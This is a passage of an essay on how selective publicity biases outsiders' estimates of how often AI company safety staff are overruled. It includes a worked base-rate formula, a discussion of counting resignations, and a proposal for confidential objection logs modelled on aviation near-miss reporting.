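
All this evidence is skewed toward cases where safety staff failed to change a decision. A researcher whose objection is rejected may resign and tell a newspaper, but when managers accept an objection and change the model, people outside the company usually don't hear about it.

Suppose safety staff raise 100 serious objections in a year, and managers accept 70 and reject 30. The public learns of 12 of the rejections and 3 of the acceptances. An outsider then counts 15 cases, of which 12, or 80%, are failures, although managers rejected only 30% of the objections. In general, if f is the true share of failures, a is the chance that a failure becomes public and b is the chance that a success does, the share of failures in the public record is

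f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b).

Selective publicity can also make failures look rarer than they are. Companies like to announce that they have held back a dangerous model, and until 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. If a failure has a 10% chance of becoming public and a success has a 40% chance, a 30% failure rate looks like about 10%. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI chose to explain its decision at a time when it badly wanted to look careful. People outside the companies don't know how likely failures or successes are to become public, so they can't work out from the known failures how often safety staff are overruled.

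Resignations are also hard to count correctly. Infobae reports that at least 14 senior people left OpenAI in 2026, but that includes managers in operations and products as well as safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) mentions that the former chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer were among those leaving. Judging safety by departures from safety teams requires knowing whether those teams lose people faster than the rest of the company. The testimony of people who stay is skewed in the company's favor, because staff who found the work hopeless have left and many who remain own shares.

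Wiblin thinks pressure from inside and outside the companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. This is a more hopeful view of inside influence than 80,000 Hours took in its 2024 review. He argues that many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and that managers fear it will be harder to keep and hire talented people if staff decide they work for the bad guys. This is plausible, but it applies to any employee the company would hate to lose. A pretraining researcher who threatens to leave may worry managers more than a threat modeller does. Wiblin's cases, too, are ones that became public.

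Aviation has partly solved the same problem. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses in confidence to a programme that NASA runs, so investigators can study them. AI companies could similarly record each serious objection, with the date, the person who decided on it and the outcome, and let the embedded evaluators publish the totals. A few years of totals would show whether managers accept objections only when a fix is cheap. Until then, a safety employee's private notes on which of her objections changed anything are better evidence about her job than any count of resignations, though nobody outside the company can check them.
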